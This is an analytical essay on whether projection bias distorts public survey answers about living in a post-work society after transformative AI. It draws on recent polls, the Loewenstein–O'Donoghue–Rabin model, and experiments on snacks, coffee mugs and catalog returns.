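# Projection bias in public preferences about life after transformative AI

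## What a survey about life after transformative AI can measure

Pollsters and research groups now ask members of the public whether they would want to live in a society where AI does most paid work and income no longer depends on a job. Almost nobody has lived in such a post-work society, so respondents have to judge it by their present tastes. Economists and psychologists have found that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which they call projection bias. If this bias shapes the survey answers, plans based on those answers may serve tastes that people will no longer have. But people can also reject a life without work for other reasons, some of which involve no mistake.

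Surveys have asked this question in several ways. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks, one that guarantees everyone a job on better terms than today's and one that guarantees everyone an income and no longer centres on work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports on a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work.

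Both versions presuppose transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Whitepaper* (2026) uses the word more loosely, applying "transformative technology" to any advance likely to alter society significantly. The stricter sense matters here because a change on the scale of the industrial revolution alters people as well as their incomes. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform humans at intellectual tasks, with the steam engine, which outperformed them at tasks of strength. She argues that as physical strength lost its value as a source of status and income, families, communities and ideas of human value changed along with the labour market.

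AI is already part of working life for many survey respondents. Over half of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents, a young and digitally active group, used it daily, and six in ten knew someone who had lost a job to automation. In *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), Perrigo reported chief executives' warnings that AI may soon do many white-collar tasks and bring the highest unemployment in living memory. (UBI is universal basic income, a guaranteed payment to every citizen.) Companies and politicians have begun to propose remedies, such as the public wealth fund OpenAI has suggested for Americans, and the survey's organisers want public deliberation to shape these plans.

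### Four sources of a "no"

A bus driver who answers no to the question may have the wrong circumstances in mind. She may be thinking of a colleague who lost his job last year, fell behind on rent and sat at home while his friends were at work. In the society the pollster means, her income would be secure and her friends would be free in the afternoon too. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, give the example of people who plan to get a dog and imagine a loyal companion that fetches the newspaper, but then live with an animal that chews shoes and wants to go out in the freezing rain. Mistaken ideas about automation are probably common. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found limited knowledge of AI and automation among 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy.

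A better description could reverse the driver's answer without changing anything she cares about. Philosophers distinguish such cases from preference change in the full sense, in which a person comes to want different things for their own sake, as when someone who loved the city for forty years now longs for quiet. A person who turns down a flat because she thinks it is damp, then takes it on learning that it is dry, still has the same tastes.

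Respondents can depart from the pollster's description without making a mistake, though. The driver may not believe the income would keep coming. More than half of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents distrusted their government to do what is right. Someone who answers with that distrust in mind is judging a future she finds more likely than the one in the questionnaire.

Now suppose that the driver has the circumstances right, down to the monthly payment and the free afternoons, but misjudges how she would feel about them after some years. This error is called projection bias. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin modeled it formally in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They argue that people tend to foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. For example, a person who books a summer holiday in winter knows that she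 will want less warmth by July, but may still choose somewhere too hot.

In the model, a person's tastes depend on her "state", which is whatever fixes those tastes at a given time: hunger, a habit, an illness, a job. Loewenstein and colleagues use kidney dialysis to show how a state differs from a circumstance. Being a dialysis patient is the circumstance, and how accustomed the patient has become to it is the state. For the driver, living without a job is the circumstance, and the state is how used to it she is. When a pollster asks her to imagine her tenth year without work, she answers partly with the tastes of someone who drove a bus this morning. (The formal model treats her forecast as a weighted blend of those tastes and the ones she would really have by then.)

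Projection bias can therefore occur only where tastes would change. If ten years without work would not change the driver's tastes, her present tastes are a good guide. To show that an answer is biased, a researcher needs evidence about how people's tastes change once they stop working, not just the fact that the respondent has a job. The bias can also favour a life without work. At the end of a double shift, the driver might say yes because she longs for rest, and overlook how little she would long for it after a month of sleeping late.

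A respondent can also forecast her tastes correctly and refuse all the same. The driver expects that after a few years of games and long breakfasts she would be content, and she says no because she does not want to become a person whom that contents. Some of the reasons that respondents gave the Collective Intelligence Project have this shape. One wrote that pay for doing nothing "would make us lazy and ruin our civilization"; another expected most people to become addicted to games instead of pursuing other interests. Both objections concern what people would turn into, and neither requires that anyone be unhappy. (Both also rest on a claim about how people would behave, and if that claim is false, the respondent has the circumstances wrong after all.)

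A refusal of this kind is not an error, because the person refusing has made no false forecast. A father may know that if he left his children, he would stop missing them within a few years. He does not have to count that as a reason to leave, and a psychologist who told him how well he would adapt would be telling him nothing new. What he values now differs from what he would value then. Whether he may put his present values ahead of his later ones is a hard ethical question, and measuring his later mood would not settle it.

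Finally, the driver may hold a value that would survive the change. One of the survey's respondents wrote, "Because working is part of my purpose in life." If the driver would still feel after ten secure years that nobody needed her, her forecast is accurate and her "no" is well founded. A value can also last even as people adapt and their feelings about new circumstances fade. The driver might be in good spirits on most days of that tenth year and still judge that a life of depending on whoever owns the machines is worse than the one she had.

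Pollsters who hear only a "no" cannot tell these cases apart, and follow-up questions help only up to a point. A fuller description should change the answer of a respondent who misunderstood the circumstances. Asking "Do you think you would come to like it?" should identify respondents who refuse such a life even though they expect they would. But a respondent with a strong projection bias and one with a lasting value may well both say that they would not want such a life and would not come to like it. Both are sincere and equally sure. They differ in whether their tastes would later change, which no interview today can observe.

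Of the four, only projection bias is a bias in how people predict their future tastes, and it predictably skews those predictions towards the tastes they have now. A respondent who pictures the circumstances wrongly is making a mistake about the world, which can skew answers in any direction depending on what the respondent has heard.

### Impact bias and focalism

Projection bias is one of several errors in affective forecasting, the prediction of how one will feel in a future situation. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and they usually overestimate both. Psychologists call this impact bias.

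Wilson and Gilbert trace part of it to the way people adapt. When something surprising happens to people, they pay attention to it, react strongly, and then look for an explanation. As they come to understand the event, it starts to seem normal and they feel less strongly about it. People often explain events quickly and unconsciously, so they leave this step out when they forecast their feelings. A student can easily imagine her joy at an unexpected top grade, but she has much more trouble imagining herself a little later, when she has explained the grade and seldom thinks about it.

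Impact bias is the result of overestimating how strong a future feeling will be or how long it will last. Projection bias, the influence of present tastes on a forecast, is often a cause of it. If the driver forgets that she would get used to life without a job, she will exaggerate how miserable it would make her, and both terms apply. Adam Smith blamed much human misery on "over-rating the difference between one permanent situation and another", a remark that Loewenstein and colleagues quoted at the start of their paper. Projection bias can also make a forecast too weak, which is the reverse of impact bias. Shoppers who have just eaten, for example, underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

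Focalism, by contrast, is an error of attention in which a person thinks about one feature of a future and forgets the rest. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) illustrates it with a study by Schkade and Kahneman. People in California and the American Midwest reported almost the same satisfaction with life, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both groups predicted that Californians would score about 0.6 points higher. They focused on the weather, which Californians did like better, and neglected the many things that matter more. A survey respondent who hears "a society without work" may likewise think of the missing job and overlook the meals, children and neighbours that would fill much of her day with or without one.

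The remedy for focalism is to have people think about everything else that will occupy them. Wilson and Gilbert report that this exercise tempered football fans' forecasts of how a win or a loss would affect them. It failed with serious illness, where healthy people rate patients' quality of life lower than patients do. Loewenstein and colleagues recount that when Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a range of such exercises, the healthy people's estimates fell further. Careful thought about adaptation sometimes brought the estimates closer to the patients' own. Unlike a football match, an illness is a condition people live in and get used to. Life without paid work is probably more like illness in this respect. If so, a questionnaire that merely reminds people of their friends and hobbies would leave much of the error in place.

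### Prediction, evaluation and choice

The driver's "no" also depends on what she thought the pollster wanted from her. She could take "Would you want to live in such a society?" as a request to predict how she would feel there, to evaluate the society, or to choose between it and another. Respondents can separate such judgments when the question is worded clearly enough. Perrigo notes that 40% of respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey thought it likely that their job would be automated within ten years, but only 21% thought that it should be. The 40% were predicting events rather than their feelings, but the gap shows that people do not simply approve of what they expect.

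Predictions of feeling are the only answers that later experience can prove right or wrong, and projection bias distorts them directly. The questioner still has to specify which feeling. Stevenson distinguishes life satisfaction, which rises with income both within and between countries, from a sense of meaning in life, which does not clearly do so. In Gallup data from 132 nations, people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones but less likely to say that their lives had an important purpose. The driver might therefore be right to expect both that she would be more satisfied without work and that her life would mean less to her.

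People can evaluate a society without considering their own feelings. Someone may expect to enjoy life without work and still think the arrangement unfair, or bad for the young. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 American voters wrote in their own words what people should do for income and purpose if AI keeps taking over work. The word "should" invites answers about how everyone ought to live. Projection bias affects such an evaluation only to the extent that the evaluation depends on a forecast of how people would come to feel, and an objection to inequality, for example, may not depend on one.

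Choices are harder to interpret. Economists have traditionally inferred what makes people better off from what they choose, and Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that this inference assumes complete rationality. Projection bias can make the inference wrong, because a person may choose a life that she will like less than the one she turned down. The inference can also be wrong when the person is rational. The driver who does not want to become contented with games knowingly picks the life she expects to enjoy less. Choices also depend on the alternatives offered. The people who preferred guaranteed jobs in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey were choosing jobs with shorter hours and better conditions. Some of them might have taken the guaranteed income if the alternative had been the job they actually had.

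## What people say they want when surveyed

In polls from 2025 and 2026, more people rejected a society without paid work than welcomed it. The newest figures come from Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm that asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 adults about the futures AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.

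Most of these respondents also disliked other parts of such a future: 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. People who would push that button may reject any future with advanced AI, regardless of how it would change their working day. Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them. If so, they are objecting to a loss of power, and they could be right about that loss even if they later felt content.

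Blue Rose had asked its 12,000 respondents a similar question in late 2025. Younger Americans and people who did not vote in 2024 were the most likely to see the freedom to pursue their own interests as a good thing, but Ramamurti reports that fewer than 30% of either group did. Respondents also preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income.

In early 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, working with the nonprofit Windfall Trust, asked 1,041 people to choose between two futures. The "Guaranteed Jobs Society" was chosen by 52% and the "Guaranteed Income Society" by 39%; Perrigo adds that 9% had no preference. Jobs led clearly in every region with a substantial sample except North America, where the split was 47.2% to 40.8% and the organisers called the result even.

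Participants could also vote on one another's reasons. Sixty percent agreed with someone who wrote that working was part of their purpose in life, and 62% agreed with a supporter of the guaranteed income who wrote that people can do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Even more, 72%, agreed with an undecided participant who argued that a guaranteed income offers freedom while work often gives people purpose and company. The two camps seem to want much the same things. They disagree about whether people can have them without jobs, which is partly a disagreement about how people would live and feel without work.

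*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 64% of Americans agreed that by replacing people in most tasks AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% preferred the opposite statement, that AI would free people from routine tasks to find greater purpose. Opinion about the nearer future was more evenly divided in a later survey by the same group, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). In that survey, 34% expected AI to make it harder for workers to flourish within five years, and 26% expected it to become easier.

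### Questions about one's own life

People give different answers when the question is about themselves. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the AI company Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part over one week in December 2025. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the answers by what each person most wanted. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could concentrate on more demanding work. Another 11.1% wanted time for family, hobbies and rest, and 9.7% wanted financial independence.

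Many interviewees first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Someone who wanted to automate emails, for example, turned out to want more time with family. A questionnaire that allowed only one answer would have recorded this as a wish for efficiency.

Anthropic also commissioned a conventional poll from YouGov, which surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The results, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), concern AI in the present economy. When choosing from a list of 17 hopes, 48% put curing diseases in their top three. On a separate list of possible harms, job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. That result doesn't show what people who now need a job to pay the rent would think of a society in which nobody needs one.

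For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. About 81% were satisfied with their job, but a majority said they would leave it if they could have their present salary as a guaranteed income. One fifth of workers said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary.

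This can be reconciled with Blue Rose's result, even though most people would give up their own job and most also reject a world without work. A bus driver who accepts Jacobs's offer still lives among people who work, can take another job if she gets bored, and can be proud of having earned her freedom. A world without work removes those possibilities. She may also think that an income without a job would be good for her but bad for her neighbours' sons. So her willingness to resign is poor evidence that she wants a post-work society, and we learn little from her rejection of that society about whether she loves driving a bus.

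### Wording and trust

Even within one questionnaire, a change of wording can reverse a result. The Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services such as healthcare, education, transport and housing came first, with 57%, and direct cash came last, with 10%. The survey then asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, and 67% chose cash sent directly to people, while 9% chose government grants or better public services.

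The organisers suspect that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Consistent with this, 56% of respondents distrusted their government, and 48.7% named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund, more than named any other problem. A simpler possibility is that a global fund can send payments to phones more easily than it can run clinics in unfamiliar districts, so people who trust their government might also have preferred cash from the fund. The organisers could check by comparing respondents who trust their government with those who do not. If distrust is the explanation, the switch from services to cash should be much larger among the distrustful.

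Present circumstances can also shape answers about the future through distrust, without any projection bias. A respondent in a country with corrupt ministries expects them to stay corrupt.

The preference for jobs over income holds across several changes of wording, though its size varies widely. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a poll that asked 6,594 Americans in March what the government should prioritise to protect people from AI-driven job losses. Of these, 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% direct income support, and 15% no intervention. The two main options were unequal, because one promised good pay and the other only enough money to "meet their basic needs". When Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked American voters in July 2026 about each policy separately, funded by a tax on AI companies, 74% supported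 a job creation programme and 59% a universal basic income. Jobs therefore led by 37 points in the first poll and 15 in the second. Many people who rank jobs first evidently don't object to income support.

An older survey found almost no gap between support for a guaranteed income and support for paid work. In May 2017, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about a future in which machines could do many human jobs. A guaranteed income to meet every citizen's basic needs was favoured by 60%, and 58% favoured a federal programme that would pay people for tasks even if machines could do them faster and more cheaply. Gallup found less support, 48%, for a basic income only for workers who lost their jobs to AI. It is hard to say whether opinion has moved towards jobs since then, because no two of these organisations asked the same question.

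Support for a policy also depends on small details. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* describes a March 2026 test on American adults. Support for a jobs guarantee was 65% when it would be funded by a tax increase on people earning over $200,000, and 75% when the tax fell on incomes over $1 million instead, although the jobs on offer were the same. People also fill in details that the pollster leaves out. In a discussion of polling by The Argument, an American magazine, one participant noted that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000, and that public opinion on AI is still forming.

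Blue Rose's own figures suggest how unformed public opinion about AI is. When the firm asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 43% took neither side. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic, 41% were pessimistic and 15% took neither side. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, accuses Blue Rose of burying the nearly even result and leading with a more alarming one, that 69% thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF dismisses that question as science fiction. But any question about life after transformative AI is speculative, and a better objection is that respondents who have never thought about such a life will take their cues from the wording.

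### Who answered

The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these participants, 67% were under 35, and most lived in cities and spent much of their time online. The organisers describe the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. The sample's makeup is a bigger concern than chance, which alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point lead among 1,041 people. An older sample might have favoured jobs by more. Among participants aged 56 to 65, 74% agreed with one participant's claim that pay for doing nothing would make people lazy.

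Everyone in Anthropic's interviews already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Interviewing eighty thousand Claude users instead of eight hundred does not make the sample more typical of humanity. The YouGov poll is better in this respect, because the researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the American population by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. But weighting cannot correct for whatever makes some people join an online panel, or bring in people who are never online.

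These limits matter less for studying projection bias than for estimating how many people in the world want a post-work society, which requires a representative sample. Testing whether people's circumstances influence their answers mainly requires comparing people who differ in their circumstances and little else, which is difficult in any sample.

### Do the answers follow present circumstances?

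If people judge a post-work society by their present tastes, people with different present lives should judge it differently. The most suggestive evidence in the Collective Intelligence Project's data comes from people who were short of money. They generally preferred guaranteed jobs, but those who also disliked their current job split about evenly. The organisers had promised that guaranteed jobs would have shorter hours and better conditions, so a bad job today should not have mattered much. Respondents who disliked their current job may have assumed they would dislike a guaranteed one too.

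She may also have doubted the promise. If her last three employers told her the hours would be reasonable and they were not, she has some reason to expect the same from a guaranteed job. Or work may never have mattered much to her apart from the wages. Jacobs found that money was the main motive for just over a quarter of workers, and such people may well be more common among the dissatisfied. Even if projection explains the split, it is unclear who is mistaken. The dissatisfied may exaggerate how much they would dislike a guaranteed job, or the satisfied may exaggerate how much they would miss having one.

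Answers also differ between richer and poorer regions. In richer regions, the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents preferred less work to more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa leaned heavily towards higher earnings. Similarly, in Anthropic's interviews, people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business, while people in North America and Oceania were more likely to want help managing crowded lives. One person in a rich country described the problem as "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty".

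These answers need not be mistaken. A woman in Kampala who wants capital more than free time knows what she needs, and she would be mistaken only if she assumed that she would want the same after twenty years of prosperity. Neither survey asked about that. The magic-wand question in particular prompts people to name a present problem, so we should expect the answers to reflect present circumstances. Anyone who used them to plan for a much richer world would be the one making the mistake. Snapshot elicitation, which means asking people for their preferences once and treating the answer as fixed, carries this risk.

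The reasons people gave for wanting jobs point the same way. They included identity, purpose and social connection, which many people now get from employment. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 70% of American workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same of their role in the family. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo interviewed, observed that societies have organised all of these around formal paid employment. A person who has always found company at the depot may assume she would be lonely without the depot, and she would be right if nothing replaced it. But her need for company may well outlast her attachment to finding it at work.

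Some respondents did not imagine life without jobs. When Change Research asked voters about income and purpose, the most common answers named work that exists now, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, and many others recommended a skilled trade. "AI will never turn a wrench", wrote one Republican woman. The question allowed these answers because it did not say that AI would do everything. These respondents may be wrong about what machines will be able to do, but that error would not be projection bias.

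The strongest objection to the projection hypothesis comes from two questions about respondents' own jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people to define a good job in their own terms and then say whether theirs was one. Only 26.6% said yes. The organisers conclude that people "are not defending the jobs they have" but what jobs are supposed to provide at their best. If most people lack the kind of job they are asking for, contentment with their present lives is unlikely to explain why they want it.

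This objection works well against status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs, but less well against projection bias. A hungry shopper buys too much food because she is hungry at the time. In the same way, someone who has spent ten years in dull, badly run workplaces may long for a good job because she lacks one, and overlook how little she would care about it once she no longer depended on employment for money and respect. Besides, 66.8% of the same respondents said that their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, so their ideal job has something in common with their current one.

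Another result fits poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis. In Blue Rose's poll of 12,000, younger and older Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, while middle-aged Americans split more evenly. Ramamurti suggests that this may be because more of them are working. But if people with jobs projected their attachment to work, the middle-aged should have been the keenest on guaranteed jobs. They might be projecting their tiredness instead, but if researchers can cite attachment when workers choose jobs and tiredness when they choose income, no result could count against the hypothesis. To test it, researchers have to specify beforehand which present taste they expect people to project and in which direction it should push their answers.

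Experience with AI is a poor substitute for experience of life without work, but it raises the same difficulty. In Anthropic's poll, 54% of people who used AI every day at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about becoming unable to think without AI would feel significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who did not worry. So the people who relied on AI more seemed to fear reliance less. They may have lost that fear as they got used to the technology, or they may have taken up AI because they never had that fear. Anthropic thinks the lower worry among the heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

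### Asking the same people again

In every comparison so far, projection is only one possible explanation for the difference between groups. Suppose that 60% of people who like their jobs choose the jobs society and only 45% of people who dislike theirs do. Both groups could be projecting how they feel now. But people who value work for its own sake could also look harder for jobs they like, and they would still value work if all the jobs were gone. Or the two groups may have learned different things about employers, governments and machines. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports an example of differing beliefs from Pew's 37-country survey, in which people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. People in these two groups of countries may therefore give different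 answers about a post-work society even if their tastes are identical.

Pollsters can ask about people's beliefs and adjust for them, but they cannot adjust for lasting values in the same way because a single interview cannot separate those values from present tastes. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the same ambiguous gap more precise.

A researcher could look for projection bias by interviewing the same workers before and after some of them stop working. She would first ask how much they would like to live in a post-work society, and how they think they would answer after three years without a job. She would also ask what they expect of such a life, for example whether the income would keep coming and whether their friends would be free in the afternoon. The study would need some of them to stop working for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as a factory closure or a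 lottery that awards a guaranteed income. Three years later, she would ask everyone the same questions again. The answers from those who still had jobs would show how far opinion had shifted anyway, perhaps because of news about AI.

Suppose the bus driver rates a post-work society at 3 out of 10 in the first interview and predicts that she would rate it at 4 after three years without a job. If she has a lasting objection, her later rating will stay close to 3 or 4. If she rates it at 7, she foresaw only one point of a four-point change, which is what projection bias would look like. Her answers about income and friends could point to another explanation. If she had expected the payments to stop and they continued, some of the change would reflect what she learned about the payments. The researcher could check whether people whose expectations about income and friends were accurate also underestimated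 how much their rating would change.

A quicker test does not require anyone to leave a job. The researcher asks people how they would feel about a life without work ten years from now, and picks the day of each interview at random. Some people will have just finished a double shift, and others will be on the last day of a holiday. The day of the interview does not affect their tastes in ten years. If the tired people are noticeably keener on a life without work, their tiredness has influenced their forecast. Differences in lasting values cannot explain the result, because chance decided who was tired. This test would detect the influence of passing states like tiredness, but not how much people misjudge a slow change, such as getting used to having no job.

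None of the surveys described here used either design. Anthropic treats its YouGov poll as a baseline and plans to repeat it regularly, which will show whether Americans as a whole are changing their minds. But if each wave questions new people, researchers won't be able to tell whether individuals changed their answers after losing a job.

Even the longer study would not test the life the pollsters describe, because a worker who loses her job today still lives in a society that expects her to have one. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, concludes from earlier research that wellbeing outside work depends partly on whether people chose to leave, what else they have to do and how the society around them regards work. If the driver still rated a post-work society at 3 after three years at home, she might have a lasting objection to it, or she might be reacting to having had to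 justify being out of work to her neighbours.

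## The formal model and the experiments behind it

The bus driver who rates a post-work society at 3, predicts that she will come to rate it at 4 and ends up at 7 has foreseen one point of a four-point change. In the weighted blend that Loewenstein and colleagues use to model such forecasts, a single number, α, expresses the shortfall:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Utility, u, measures how good an experience is for the person who has it. The experience itself is c, which economists call consumption, though Loewenstein and colleagues include anything that affects how a person feels at the time, such as an illness, a noise or owning an object. The driver's future state is s and her present state is s′. So u(c, s) is how good life without a job will be for her once she has got used to it, and u(c, s′) is how good the same life would be for her with her present tastes.

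The projection weight, α, is the share of the forecast that comes from present taste. It runs from 0, for someone who forecasts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes her tastes will never change. The driver's forecast of 4 is one quarter of 7 plus three quarters of 3, so her α is 0.75.

Because the forecast always lies between present and future taste, the formula fits only people who get the direction of change right. An α above zero means that they underestimate its size. The one possible exception Loewenstein and colleagues know of is noise. People seem to expect to get used to it, but they tend to become more irritated. Suppose a tenant rates a noisy flat at 3, expects to rate it at 4 after a year, and then rates it at 2. No α between 0 and 1 produces that pattern. The model also could not describe someone who expects to enjoy a life of leisure more over time but instead grows bored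 with it.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee their future state correctly and misjudge only how it will feel. The driver, for example, knows that she will have got used to having no job, but doesn't know how different her days will seem by then. They add that it would make little difference if she instead underestimated how used to it she would get. She is also unaware of her error while she makes it, although she may know about the general tendency, like a shopper who avoids the supermarket when hungry.

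Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, applies the formula to tiredness and uses an example to show when the bias does harm. Anna has an exam tomorrow. Each hour of study is worth 3 units to her, and the effort of continuing rises by one unit with every hour she has already studied, so she should stop after three hours. Her α is 0.5, so in the morning, when she is fresh, she expects to get only half as tired as she will and plans to study for six hours. After two hours she lowers her plan to four hours in total, and after three she stops, as she should.

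Anna's bad forecasts did her no harm because she could revise her plan during the day. If she had promised a friend at breakfast that they would work on a project for six hours, she would have committed to too much. Someone who takes a year off and can return to her job can also revise her plan. A country that decides once how to organise its economy is closer to Anna's situation if she had made the promise.

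### The snack experiment

The cleanest numbers come from a hunger experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). The researchers asked employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that they would get a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose right after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The researchers also told each person whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. This made four groups of 50 people, and the table gives the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

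| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both rows fall from left to right, so people took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also influenced them. Among people who would be full when the snack arrived, those who were hungry when they chose were considerably more likely to ask for chocolate or crisps.

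Hungry people choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry could rely on their current appetite, as could full people choosing for a time when they would be full. If we follow Loewenstein and colleagues and treat these two groups' choices as true preferences, hunger raises the true share from 26% to 78%, a difference of 52 points. The share among hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have been 26%. It was 42%, which is 16 points too high, so their α is 16/52, or about 0.31. The share among full people choosing for a hungry afternoon should have been 78%. It was 56%, which is 22 points too low, so their α is 22/52, or about 0.42.

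These figures are rough. With 50 people in a group, chance could plausibly move a share by ten points, which would move α by about 0.2. Counts elsewhere in Read and van Leeuwen's paper imply shares of 44% and 54% instead of 42% and 56%, which would change the two values of α to 0.35 and 0.46. There is also no good evidence that hungry people forecast better than full ones, because the researchers found no significant difference between their errors.

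The calculation also treats the share of people choosing a snack as if it were a utility. Each person picked one snack, so the share measures how many people preferred chocolate to an apple, not how strongly they preferred it. If many of them were nearly indifferent, a small change in appetite could change many choices at once. The group's α of 0.31 also may not describe anyone in it. The group would have produced the same 42% if 31% of the hungry workers had assumed that they would be just as hungry next week and the other 69% had forecast perfectly.

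A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. In all four groups, more people took an unhealthy snack. Among those who were full both times, the share rose from 26% to about 70%. Projection bias cannot explain this increase, because these people were in the same state on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever they can have immediately.

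They illustrate present bias with a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar. Suppose the apple gives 25 units of satisfaction now and 200 later, while the chocolate gives 100 now and 100 later. A person who counts everything later at half its value scores the apple at 125 and the chocolate at 150, so she takes the chocolate. If she has to choose a week ahead, all the benefits of both lie in the future, so she halves them all and picks the apple, which scores 112.5 to the chocolate's 100.

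Read and van Leeuwen compare the people who planned to eat fruit with smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how much they will want the next one, but they expect to have more self-control later than they have now. If that is right, the 26% partly reflects what full people wanted their later selves to eat, rather than what they thought they would enjoy. A survey respondent who says that people ought to keep working may likewise be setting a rule for her later self, in which case we would be wrong to score her answer as a failed prediction.

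### Coffee mugs

Tastes also change with ownership, as in the endowment effect, where people value an object more once they have it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants and not to others. The owners wanted $6.37 on average to part with a mug, and the others would pay only $1.85 for one. The researchers then paid people for accurately guessing the other side's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39.

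Both guesses lie between the guesser's own price and the right answer. The formula gives an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers, close to the figures for snacks. Because the guesses are amounts of money, the calculation avoids the problem with group shares. However, the participants were predicting what other people would do, and people may be better or worse at predicting what they themselves would do.

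Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug and asked what they would sell it for if they owned it, then later gave them the mug and asked again. The average price rose from a predicted $3.73 to an actual $5.40 at Carnegie Mellon University, and from $3.27 to $4.56 at the University of Pittsburgh. So the students underestimated how attached they would become to the mug within a single session.

Other students in the same experiment received a mug without making any prediction. They asked for even more, $6.46 and $4.98, according to a 2002 draft of the paper by Loewenstein and colleagues. The groups were small, so this may be chance, but people who have named a low figure may also be reluctant to move far from it. Anyone who interviews workers before and after they lose their jobs should therefore ask only some of them for predictions in the first round. Otherwise, a person who predicted a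 4 might stay near 4 to be consistent, and the researcher would mistake this for a good forecast.

In the same draft, Loewenstein and colleagues model how projection bias affects a seller's asking price. Suppose giving up a mug hurts her by an amount L at first, but she is used to being without it by the next period. If she foresees this, she asks for L plus the value of the use she would have got from the mug. If she has projection bias, she expects a fraction α of the hurt to continue, so she adds αL for the next period. The model stops there, but if we extended it to ten later periods, she would count the loss as (1 + 10α)L, which is five times its true size when α is 0.4.

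An employed person considering a society without work faces a trade of this kind, with many years to follow the loss. Even a moderate α could then lead them to refuse very firmly. This holds only if the sense of loss really fades, and it may not fade for a job even if it does for a mug.

### Coats, cars and swimming pools

Economists have also looked for this bias in people spending their own money. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather goods. A winter coat lasts for years, so the temperature on the day of the order should hardly matter to someone who forecasts well. But someone who orders on a cold day may overestimate how much she will want the coat, and later return it. They found that customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder.

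That effect is small in absolute terms. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, give it as 0.57 percentage points, or about one extra return in every 175 orders. Returns are still good evidence because they record a second judgment by the same customer, whereas sales could rise in cold weather simply because people remember they need a coat.

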